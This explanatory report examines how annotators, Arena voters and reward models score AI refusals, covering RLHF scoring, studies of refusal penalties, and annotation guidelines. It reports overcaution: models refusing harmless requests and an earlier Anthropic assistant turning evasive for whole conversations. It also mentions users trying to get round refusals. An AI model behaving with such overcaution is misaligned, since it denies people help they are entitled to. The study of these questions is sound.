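# How human preference annotators and reward models score refusals

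## What is a refusal, and how does a comparison become a reward?

Companies that build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them in part on comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices and can then score any response. The developer trains the assistant to produce responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some of the responses are refusals, in which the assistant declines to do all or the main part of what the user asked. If people or reward models rate a refusal lower or higher than an answer to the same request, the assistant learns partly from that gap. When the refusal is rated lower, the gap is called the refusal penalty.

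### Reasons and forms

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) labels more than 8,600 refusals from public training datasets and divides the reasons into things a model should not do and things it cannot do. A should-not refusal, or safety refusal, is based on possible harm, ethics or policy ("I won't explain how to open that lock, because a burglar could use the same method"). In a cannot refusal, the assistant may lack an ability ("I can't look at the photo of your lock, since I only read text") or knowledge ("I don't know which lock the previous owner fitted"). Refusing for lack of knowledge is called abstention. It covers questions about events after the model's training data ends, questions about obscure facts missing from that data, and questions nobody knows the answer to.

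The reason for a refusal matters for scoring because it changes the kind of response the refusal is compared with. A safety refusal is compared with a response that might do harm, while an abstention is compared with one that might be false. A rater who doesn't check the facts may not notice a false response.

Refusals often mix reasons. A text-only model asked for a graphic image has grounds to refuse on both the cannot and should-not sides, so von Recum and colleagues gave up on mutually exclusive categories. They also dropped "ethical considerations" as a separate category because appeals to ethics accompanied nearly every other reason on the should-not side.

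Refusals also differ in form. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets out five ways to respond to a doubtful request, from flat refusal to full compliance. The invented examples below all respond to someone asking how to open their own front door without the key.

| Form | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines and gives no reason | "I can't help with that." |
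| Explained refusal | Declines and gives the reason | "I can't help with that, because the same steps would help someone break in." |
| Redirection | Declines, then offers something related | "I can't teach lock-picking, but I can tell you how to find a reputable locksmith." |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information, leaves out actionable detail, never says that it declines | "Most door locks contain a row of sprung pins, and locksmiths move them with small hand tools." |
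| Compliance | Does what the user asked | "Put a tension wrench in the bottom of the keyway, then lift the pins one at a time…" |

Zheng and colleagues count partial compliance as a type of refusal, but a reader of such a response would see no refusal in it, so it makes more sense to treat it as a separate category. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term differently in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, for a response that completes a recognisable part of the task and leaves the rest undone. Anyone comparing refusal rates across papers needs to check how each one classifies these cases.

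Li and colleagues also provide the best recent description of refusals. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, and 77% of the 3,200 responses did not comply. Of those, 70% cited harm, illegality or ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. Because every prompt was harmful, the 1% figure does not measure how common abstentions are in ordinary use. Nine in ten declined explicitly. More than half offered to help with something else, and 39% supplied a substitute.

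Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in over 90% of their refusals, and that by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. Much of the public preference data dates from the earlier period, so a reward model that learned from it has mostly been trained on apologetic refusals, which current models from these two companies rarely produce. This is a reason for some caution in applying old measurements to current models.

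### From a comparison to a score

The standard recipe has three stages and comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, paid contractors write example responses to a set of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes a language model to imitate them. Annotators then compare the model's responses, and the developer trains a reward model on those comparisons. The final stage is reinforcement learning.

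In the second stage, the developer samples the model twice on the prompt about the locked front door and gets one set of instructions and one explained refusal. An annotator reads both and picks the instructions. The dataset stores this choice as a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

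Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that developers usually reduce this mark to chosen or rejected before training, which removes the difference between a narrow win and a large one. He adds that "chosen" only means better than the alternative on the screen. A refusal can win against dangerous instructions and lose to a careful general answer, and neither result shows whether the refusal was a good response in itself.

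People are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use stored memories, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and came down on the same side 68% of the time. The sample is small and has nothing to do with refusals, but figures like this are why a reward model predicts the probability of a choice. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

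P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A to a given prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Lambert derives the formula above in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF. He gives each response a positive strength p and assumes that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). He then writes each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, and divides the numerator and denominator by e^(r(A)) to get the formula.

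*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also gives a psychological interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model. An annotator attaches a hidden value to each response, random noise shifts both values at the moment of choosing, and the annotator picks the response with the higher noisy value. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model.

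The reward model itself is normally a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make this loss small, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose that annotators choose the answer over the refusal 80% of the time. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability matches the observed share, so σ(gap) = 0.8 and the gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The average loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero and 0.50 at 1.39. It rises to 0.65 at a gap of 3, because the predicted probability is then too high and the one comparison in five that the refusal wins adds a large loss. A 60% share would give a gap of 0.41, and a 90% share a gap of 2.20.

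The 80% could come from a group in which four annotators in five always choose the answer and the fifth always chooses the refusal, or from one in which every annotator chooses the answer four times in five. The developer pools the choices, so the fitted gap is 1.39 either way. Most pairs in a real dataset also have only one label or a few, so the model has to infer the 80% from many similar pairs.

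Only the difference between scores for the same prompt has meaning. If the answer scores 2.00 and the refusal 0.61, adding 100 to both leaves the difference, the predicted probability and the loss unchanged. The amount added can even vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy, where the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

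If a refusal scores 0.6 on the lock question and −1.0 on a tax question, the data don't show that it did better on the lock question, because no annotator compared the two. Measuring a refusal penalty requires an answer and a refusal to the *same* prompt. An average score for refusals across a whole dataset can mislead badly because it mixes the penalty with the arbitrary baseline the model gives each prompt.

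Another problem is that each response gets only one score. The annotator with the lock question has to weigh at least whether the response would get the user through the door and whether it would help a burglar. Honesty, tone and length also matter, and Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes the reward model as compressing all of these into a single number. Suppose annotators split evenly, half choosing the instructions because they are useful and half choosing the refusal because it is safe. The fitted gap is zero, as it is for two near-identical answers that nobody can tell apart, so sharp disagreement about values produces the same training signal as indifference.

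Some developers collect separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, but the last stage of training still maximises one quantity, which requires a trade-off between the two. If nobody sets that trade-off explicitly, it depends on the annotators' instructions and habits and on the mix of prompts in the dataset.

In that last stage the policy generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For each response y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

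r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives the response and π_start(y|x) the probability under the model from which training began. The second term, averaged over responses, is the KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to its starting point, where the reward model's scores are more trustworthy, and β sets how tightly. A response type with a lower score tends to become rarer, within the limits that the penalty sets. InstructGPT's final stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, so whatever score a refusal got there was the reward model's extrapolation from comparisons that people had made on other material.

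Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so everything above about gaps also applies to it.

### Who or what is doing the scoring

Claims about what "people prefer" can rest on very different people, and sometimes on no people at all.

Users who vote on responses judge them by their own standards. They typed the request themselves and want the result, so a refusal leaves them without what they wanted. On Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, users see responses from two models and pick one or declare a tie. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users pairs of responses in much the same way.

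Unlike a user, a paid annotator loses nothing personally when a response refuses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as annotators, screened them partly for skill at spotting harmful output, and gave them detailed written instructions. If the instructions call for a refusal, annotators may choose one that would irritate them as users. Most of the prompts came from customers, so the annotators had to guess what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could guess wrong. The annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

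Participants in academic studies fall somewhere between annotators and users, because they have no labelling guidelines to apply but don't need the answer either. Zheng and colleagues, for example, recruited 480 people online, gave each of them requests with an assigned motive, benign or malicious, and collected their reactions on seven-point scales.

Reward models only estimate what annotators would choose. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from four-fifths of their annotators, the models predicted 69.6% of the remaining annotators' choices, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they were trained on. That accuracy is respectable given how often annotators disagree with each other, but the models' predictions still differ from many labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied an independent reward model to several public preference datasets. In four of them,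 the model ranked the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of those labels came from GPT-4, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the label or the model was wrong. Because such mismatches are common, evidence of a penalty for refusals in the labels is only weak evidence of one in a reward model, and vice versa.

An AI judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to compare or grade responses. It usually returns a verdict in words, such as A, B or tie, which can change with the wording of the prompt. Lambert reports that AI judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests designed for reward models, though they are cheaper to set up and developers use them widely. Researchers also use AI judges to sort responses rather than rank them. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify their 3,200 responses, after checking that it matched human labels on 95 of 100 cases when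 deciding whether a response had complied. It declined to classify about 0.5% of the main batch. Sorting is easier than ranking because the judge only has to decide whether a response refused, not whether it should have.

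## Do people choose refusals less often than answers?

Users who vote on chatbot responses choose refusals much less often than answers. The main evidence is *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), which analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Arena, the public voting site. Safety refusals won 8% of their comparisons, and standard answers won 36%. It is unclear how much of that gap the refusals cause, because models refuse particular kinds of request, and the people who send those requests may behave differently from other users whatever response they get.

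### Votes on Arena

Pasch started from a public set of 57,477 Arena conversations and kept the 49,938 that consist of one prompt and two responses, so that nothing later in the conversation could affect the vote. That left 99,876 responses, too many to read, so he needed software to recognise refusals.

To build the classifier, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", which turned up about 6,700 pairs of responses. He labelled 3,500 responses from those pairs by hand and fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, an older language model often used to classify text, to reproduce his labels. On labelled responses held back from training, the classifier picked the right one of five categories 88% of the time. Pasch also had GPT-4 Turbo label the 3,500 responses, and it agreed with him well beyond chance (a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). He reviewed 50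 of the disagreements and sided with his own label in 49, though an independent reviewer's judgment would be stronger evidence.

Two of Pasch's five categories are refusals. His "ethical refusals" are what this report calls safety refusals. His "technical refusals" combine missing abilities with missing knowledge, so they can't show how "I don't know" fares by itself. He counted responses that cited both ethics and a lack of ability as safety refusals. Two more categories are answers with a disclaimer, which mention an ethical or technical limit but still attempt the task.

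The last two columns below follow from Pasch's rounded rates.

| Response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, leaving out ties | Won, counting a tie as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% | 52% |
| Answer with ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% | 52% |
| Answer with technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% | 46% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% | 36% |
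| Safety refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% | 29% |

Some of these responses competed against other refusals, which inflates their win rates. Against standard answers, safety refusals won only 4% of the time, technical refusals 13%, and answers with an ethical disclaimer 27%. Voters were therefore much more tolerant of a model that voiced a concern and then did the task than of one that refused because of it.

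Classifier errors probably make the gap look smaller than it is, because any standard answers the classifier mistook for refusals would raise the refusals' win rate.

Pasch also ran linear regressions that held constant which models were competing, how long both responses were, how closely each resembled the prompt, and what type of response the opponent gave. With these held constant, safety refusals won 37.5 percentage points less often than standard answers, and technical refusals won 21.4 points less often. The first gap is larger than standard answers' 36% win rate, which is possible because a linear regression doesn't keep its predictions between 0 and 100%. The order of the two refusal types is therefore more trustworthy than the sizes of the gaps.

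Pasch suggests that voters mind safety refusals more than technical ones because a safety refusal can come across as a judgement on the user, while "I don't have access to live prices" sounds like an ordinary limitation. Another possibility is that the technical refusals were up against worse answers. If one model says it can't look up today's gold price and the other invents one, some voters will notice and choose the refusal. Arena votes come without reasons, so these data can't separate the two explanations.

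### What a tie does to the win rate

Safety refusals won 8% of their comparisons, tied 41% and lost 51%. Standard answers also tied in nearly a third of their comparisons, so the benchmark for the refusals' 8% is the standard answers' win rate of 36%, not 50%.

A tie on Arena can mean that both responses were good or that neither was useful. In the site's 2025 data, voters can mark a tie or mark both responses as unsatisfactory (*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, 2026), but many analyses, including Pasch's, use a single category for votes without a winner. Some of the ties involving refusals probably come from prompts that both models refused, where the voter had little reason to prefer either response.

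Ties also affect a model's rating on the site. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that arena-style voting adjusts both models' ratings after a draw. A draw usually counts as half a win for each model, so a model that refuses and ties with a highly rated opponent can gain from the result.

The size of the refusal penalty depends a good deal on how ties are treated. Excluding them widens the gap between standard answers and safety refusals from 28 points to about 39, while counting each tie as half a win narrows it to about 23. In Bradley–Terry units, without ties, 8 wins to 51 losses put a safety refusal ln(51/8), or about 1.85, below its typical opponent. With ties as half-wins, the figure is about 0.92. A developer who trains a reward model on these votes could therefore halve or double the penalty through a data-cleaning decision unrelated to refusals.

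### Which refusals lose by less

Pasch ran the prompts that drew safety refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text on topics such as violence, hate and crime. The tool flagged only 30% of them. Many of the rest were light-hearted or ambiguous, such as jokes or questions about cheating in video games. On flagged prompts, safety refusals won 11% of comparisons, lost 43% and tied 45%. On unflagged prompts, they won 7%, lost 55% and tied 38%.

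Pasch concludes that users accept a refusal more readily when the request is plainly inappropriate. That is plausible, but these figures don't control for the other model's response. The other model is more likely to refuse a flagged prompt too, and that alone would produce fewer losses and more ties, even if voters felt no differently about refusals. Any extra acceptance was also limited, since refusals on flagged prompts still lost about four times as often as they won.

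He breaks the flagged prompts down by category and reports win rates of 15–17% for hate and illegal activity, and 5% for sexual or violent content. These figures are weak evidence, partly because only 41 prompts fall under hate and 42 under sexual content. The published rates for sexual content also match those for violent content in every column, despite very different counts, and the rates for the two categories of illegal activity match each other in the same way. These matches suggest a copying error.

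Length made a larger difference. Among safety refusals, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher. Pasch takes this as support for refusals that include an explanation or offer an alternative. But longer responses also did better overall, by 7.9 points per standard deviation, so much of this may come from voters' general preference for long responses. He found no clear effect of length for technical refusals.

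Pasch measured how similar each refusal was to its prompt using embeddings, which represent texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. A refusal that mentions the topic of the request scores as more similar to the prompt than "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with a win rate 1.6 points higher for safety refusals and 2.5 points higher for technical ones. These effects are small compared with the penalty for refusing, so better wording by this measure would still leave a safety refusal's win rate far below that of a standard answer.

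### Refusals in models of choice

Economists analyse votes like these with discrete choice models. Such a model assumes that each option has some value to the chooser, part of which depends on features that the researcher can measure and part of which is random, and that people pick the option with the highest total. The Bradley–Terry model is a simple case with two options and no measured features. A minimal version that puts a price on refusals would be

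value = quality − (a + b × risk) × refusal + noise

where "refusal" is 1 if the response refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and "risk" measures how sensitive the prompt is. The cost of a refusal is then a for a harmless prompt, and b sets how that cost changes as prompts become riskier. Pasch's figures for flagged prompts hint that b is negative, meaning that refusals cost less on risky prompts, subject to the doubt about opponents that also refused.

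Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, use Arena data to model both the user's decision whether to send a risky prompt and the choice of which language model gives the best response, given that it may refuse. They find that proprietary models give better responses and hold larger market shares, but also refuse more often. As a result, lower-quality open-source models can compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated around proprietary ones.

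This implies that some users with risky prompts would take an answer from a weaker model over a refusal from a stronger one, which fits Pasch's results, but it doesn't translate into a number of votes lost per refusal. The market shares also depend on an extra step, because Arena users aren't choosing a product. The site picks two models at random and hides their names until the user has voted. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) explains this step, which is to estimate the value of individual responses from the votes, then average over the prompts that a typical user sends to get the value of a whole model. Caoui's own estimates concern style, and he finds that voters strongly dislike tentative responses. A tentative answer is not a refusal, but the finding suggests that it may share some of what voters dislike in refusals.

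### Is it the refusal or the prompt?

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, summarizes Pasch's result as safety refusals cutting the win rate from 36% to 8%, but the two figures come from different prompts. Models gave standard answers to requests of every kind, while safety refusals were concentrated on requests that at least one model declined. The 4% win rate of safety refusals against standard answers is better evidence, because both models in each pair faced the same prompt and one of them answered it. It still doesn't show how the refusing model would have done if it had answered. That model might have given a weaker answer than its opponent on that sort of request and often lost anyway.

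The problem is worse in ordinary chat, where the user sees only one response. Kireyev looked at whether users send another message after a refusal. In one of his cases, the 2023 open chatbot Koala-13b, his figures imply that among prompts with at least a slight sign of risk, about 8% of users continued after a refusal and about 29% after an answer, a raw gap of 21 points. But they also imply that only about 11% of the users who were refused would have continued if Koala had answered, because people who sent prompts like theirs tended to leave early anyway. The refusal itself therefore accounts for only about 3 points of the gap, and the 95% confidence interval, from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 0.2, includes zero.

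To separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of the prompt, Kireyev uses the fact that chatbots' responses are partly random. The same model may refuse a borderline prompt one time and answer it another, so chance determines who sees the refusal, as in a randomized experiment.

1. He takes conversations from two public logs: LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a research demo that ran in 2023, and WildChat, from a free chatbot that used OpenAI's models. They give him 354,127 conversations with 15 models. Four of the models appear in two samples each, which makes 19 cases.
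2. GPT-5.4-mini, acting as an AI judge, labels the first response in each conversation as a refusal or not. A second classifier, WildGuard, fills in where OpenAI's content filter blocks the judge. The two agree on 89% of the responses that both label.
3. He records whether the user sends another message.
4. He describes each prompt by its embedding and by a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool, then drops prompts that score 0.01 or less.
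5. He compares the users who met a refusal with users who sent similar prompts to the same model and got an answer.

He makes the final comparison in four ways. Two of them pair conversations with similar prompts or similar risk scores. The main estimate, however, uses all the remaining conversations and adjusts for differences between prompts statistically, so it isn't strictly a comparison of near-identical prompts. It can be written as

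effect = (1/N) × [ Σ over refusals (Y − m) − Σ over answers (Y − m) × e/(1 − e) ]

N is the number of refusals, and Y is 1 if the user sent another message and 0 otherwise. The other two quantities are predictions made from the prompt alone, where m is the probability that the user would continue after an answer and e is the probability that the model would refuse. The first sum adds up how far Y fell below m after refusals. The second uses conversations in which the model answered to correct errors in m, giving most weight to prompts that the model was likely to refuse. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either m or e is correct.

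One of Kireyev's examples is a request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. The exact prompt appears ten times in the log for GPT-4 Turbo, which refused nine times and complied once. In one of the refused conversations, m was 0.29 and the user left, which contributes −0.29 to the first sum. In the answered conversation, m was 0.37, e was about 0.50, and the user also left. This adds about 0.37 to the total, because the prediction overestimated how many users stay after an answer. The two values of m differ because Kireyev predicts each conversation with models fitted to other parts of the data. A naive comparison would attribute the first departure to the refusal, even though the user who received an answer also left.

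### What happens after a refusal

Thirteen of the 19 cases had enough data for a precise estimate by Kireyev's criteria, which include at least 500 refusals. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of users who sent another message. "Risky" marks samples for which he gathered extra prompts with elevated risk scores.

| Model | Log | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
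| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
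| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (base) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven cases, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by about 3 to 17 percentage points. These drops are large relative to the baseline, because most users in these logs would have left soon anyway. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev's figures imply that about 28% of users would have continued after an answer, compared with about 14% after a refusal, so the refusal roughly halved the rate.

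The other six cases show no distinguishable effect, but some of the estimates are more precise than others. The interval for GPT-4.1-mini rules out an effect larger than a fraction of a point. For GPT-4o-mini on risky prompts, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 11 points to a small gain.

Kireyev notes that the estimated loss shrinks across the three dated versions of GPT-4. He also notes that GPT-4o loses more users per refusal in general traffic than in the risky sample, which he attributes to differences between the users. Both patterns may be noise, because the confidence intervals overlap in each comparison.

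The results changed somewhat when he used WildGuard alone to label refusals. Six of the seven losses remained, but Vicuna-13b's fell to 1.8 points, with an interval that included zero. Llama-13b, which has had no training as an assistant, went from no effect to a loss of 2.4 points. This weakens his suggestion that only models with safety training are chosen less often when they refuse.

The estimate for Koala also depends on the method. Pairing similar prompts gives a loss of 10.6 points, rather than 3.1. Both are well below the raw loss of 21 points, so the prompts account for much of that gap. Adjustment doesn't always shrink the gap. On risky prompts, GPT-4o-mini's users continued slightly more often after a refusal in the raw data, but the adjusted estimate is a loss.

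The design assumes that, once prompts are matched on embedding and risk score, nothing else affects both the refusal and the user's next move. A trick phrase meant to get round a model's rules could break that assumption if the embedding misses it, because the phrase may both change the chance of a refusal and indicate a determined user. Kireyev calculates how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. For four of the seven losses, it would need to more than triple the odds of a refusal between matched prompts to overturn the result in at least one of his matched comparisons.

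Retries may also inflate the number of users who seem to leave after a refusal. Someone who abandons a refused conversation and pastes the prompt into a new one counts as lost in the first, even though they are still using the chatbot. In the three largest WildChat samples, both conversations came from the same internet address in 77–84% of the matched pairs. Kireyev therefore repeated the matching using only pairs from different addresses. The losses for the two versions of GPT-4 Turbo didn't shrink, so retries don't seem to explain them, although the prompts in these pairs are less alike.

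For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same restriction cut the apparent gain from about 7 points to 1.9, with an interval that included zero. The users' messages explain much of this. After a refusal, 41% of users' next messages were empty. An empty message made the model generate again, and it often wrote what it had just refused to write. In 78% of the non-empty messages, users retried or escalated the refused request.

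Across the 13 cases, 58% of non-empty messages after a refusal retried or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal. These users were still in the conversation but were probably not satisfied with the refusal, so Kireyev argues that his estimates understate the loss of satisfied users. RAW measures continued use rather than preference, and a user who gets a complete answer may also have no reason to write again.

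His work and Pasch's loosely agree on short refusals. For the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals lost 16.6 points and long ones 9.6. The intervals overlap, but the larger penalty for short refusals matches the Arena votes.

### Voters and paid annotators

The Arena votes and the chat logs come from people who wrote their own prompts. Many were probably testing the models. Pasch warns that Arena users are self-selected, and Kireyev describes the people in his logs as mostly enthusiasts and testers. Paid annotators, by contrast, don't need the answer, and their instructions may call for a refusal.

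The mix of prompts differs too. Most of the safety refusals in Pasch's data were responses to prompts that a moderation tool classified as acceptable, and voters had good reason to mark many of them down as over-refusals. Annotators who rate responses to prompts written to elicit harmful output will see far more refusals that their employer wants, so Pasch's 8% is a poor guide to how often an annotator would choose a refusal. A reward model trained on Arena votes learns the voters' dislike of refusals, whereas a developer who hires annotators can change how they judge refusals by rewriting their instructions.

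## What do annotation guidelines tell raters to do with a refusal?

Most published guidelines have no rule for refusals. They rank criteria such as helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness by priority, and that ranking often determines whether a refusal beats an answer. An annotator may have to choose the refusal if harmlessness comes first, but has to choose the answer if helpfulness does, even if they would personally prefer the refusal.

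### Which criterion comes first

Ouyang and colleagues told the annotators whose comparisons trained InstructGPT's reward model to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they reversed the order: "For most tasks, being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful." They write that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, but that putting them first in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work. They expected two problems with training a model to refuse: it might start refusing innocuous requests, and developers would want to adjust what it refuses because different applications carry different risks.

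A refusal of a harmful request would therefore usually have lost in the training comparisons, though it could have won in the final evaluation. Much as the priorities used in training would predict, the finished models mostly followed instructions even when that could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps the models' greatest limitation. It is hard to tell how much those priorities contributed without a second model trained on labels that put harmlessness first. The two criteria probably didn't conflict often, since annotators marked only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive.

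The evaluation instructions also make an exception: annotators should still favour a response that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is in a high-stakes area such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they should ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. To apply the exception, annotators have to estimate how much harm a response might do, which is difficult. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier asked annotators to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because annotators had to guess too much about how people would use the text.

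Some guidelines do not include harm as a criterion. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset from NVIDIA and includes its ranking guidelines. Annotators should consider first whether a response follows the instructions, then its correctness, formatting and clarity, with earlier criteria outweighing later ones. A safety refusal gets no credit for avoiding harm under these criteria, and it fails the most important one, following the instructions.

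Abstentions are more likely to score well under these guidelines. When judging correctness, annotators should prefer a response that expresses uncertainty if a question has no definite answer, and one that pushes back if a question assumes something false. This helps a model that says nobody knows the answer, but doesn't clearly help one that says "I don't know" about an obscure fact the annotator can look up.

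*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) takes part of its text from InstructGPT's guidelines but keeps only the helpfulness criterion, which Lambert defines as whatever the annotator personally finds more useful. It has no rule about harm or refusals. Its annotators are in much the same position as Arena voters, except that they didn't write the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that annotators apply the criteria they receive. Wang and colleagues asked their annotators to explain each choice in writing, then had a language model classify the explanations. About 78% discussed helpfulness and 61% correctness, while only 6% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness. The researchers credit their guidance for this, though annotators may also give the reasons they think their employer wants to read.

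Instructions to annotators may also affect how the finished model behaves. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge. When they asked the model what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that the instruction was partly responsible for this kind of hedging.

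Other factors besides guidelines also influence a reward model. The safety comparisons in RewardBench, a public test of reward models, check whether a model prefers a refusal to compliance when a request is unsafe. The Bradley–Terry reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on their data chose correctly in 90–95% of these comparisons, even though the guidelines had no criterion for harm. Much of the preference for refusing unsafe requests probably came from the model the researchers started with, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which got 83% of the same comparisons right when used as an AI judge.

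### Rules for particular requests

A developer can also list the requests that a model should decline. OpenAI explains in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (February 2023) that its annotators, whom it calls reviewers, rate possible outputs for a range of example prompts. Some of their instructions are specific, such as "do not complete requests for illegal content", while others are more general, such as avoiding a position on controversial topics. With the post, OpenAI released the part of its guidelines that covers political and controversial subjects.

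The Fortune article *‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) reports that these guidelines date from July 2022 and that OpenAI updated them that December, shortly after ChatGPT's launch. Under the guidelines, ChatGPT should decline requests for inappropriate content with a phrase such as "I can't answer that". Examples include content that promotes hatred of a protected group or glorifies violence.

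The guidelines treat controversial topics differently. ChatGPT may argue for using more fossil fuels. If a user asks it to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks, it shouldn't do so in its own voice, but it can describe the arguments that historical people and movements have made. A flat refusal would fall short because the guidelines call for a substantive response.

Under rules like these, the annotator's main decision is how to classify the request. Once a request counts as inappropriate content, the annotator should prefer a refusal, however useful the alternative is. Two annotators with the same view of what makes a good response can still give opposite labels if one reads a request as glorifying violence and the other as a question about history. OpenAI met weekly with its reviewers to answer questions and clarify the guidance. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT was refusing some requests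 it should have answered and answering some it should have refused.

A year later, OpenAI published a fuller set of rules, the *Model Spec* (2024), as a draft intended for researchers and annotators to use when creating RLHF data. OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, though it had based parts of it on earlier internal RLHF documentation. OpenAI's summary, *Introducing the Model Spec*, lists rules that include complying with the law, not providing information hazards (information that could help someone do harm) and not producing sexual or other content unsuitable for work.

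The draft also contains a rule that the assistant should never refuse to transform or analyse text that the user supplied, as Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Reveals Internal Rules for ChatGPT* (2024) reports. An annotator who applied this rule to a translation request would have to rank a competent translation above any refusal, even if the text was offensive. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) favours answering through a broader principle of maximising users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. To apply that principle to a pair of responses, annotators would still need to know what counts as safe.

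### Choosing between two harmless responses

A rule that puts harmlessness first can lead raters to reward unwanted refusals. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a case at Anthropic in which crowdworkers labelling data for an earlier assistant rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. The assistant learned to refuse many controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive responses for the rest of the conversation.

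Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests but explain why. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. In the improved response, the assistant calls this an invasion of privacy, advises against it and warns of legal trouble. They accept that evasiveness can be a virtue in some settings, but treat it as a fault in their assistant because it makes the assistant less helpful and less transparent.

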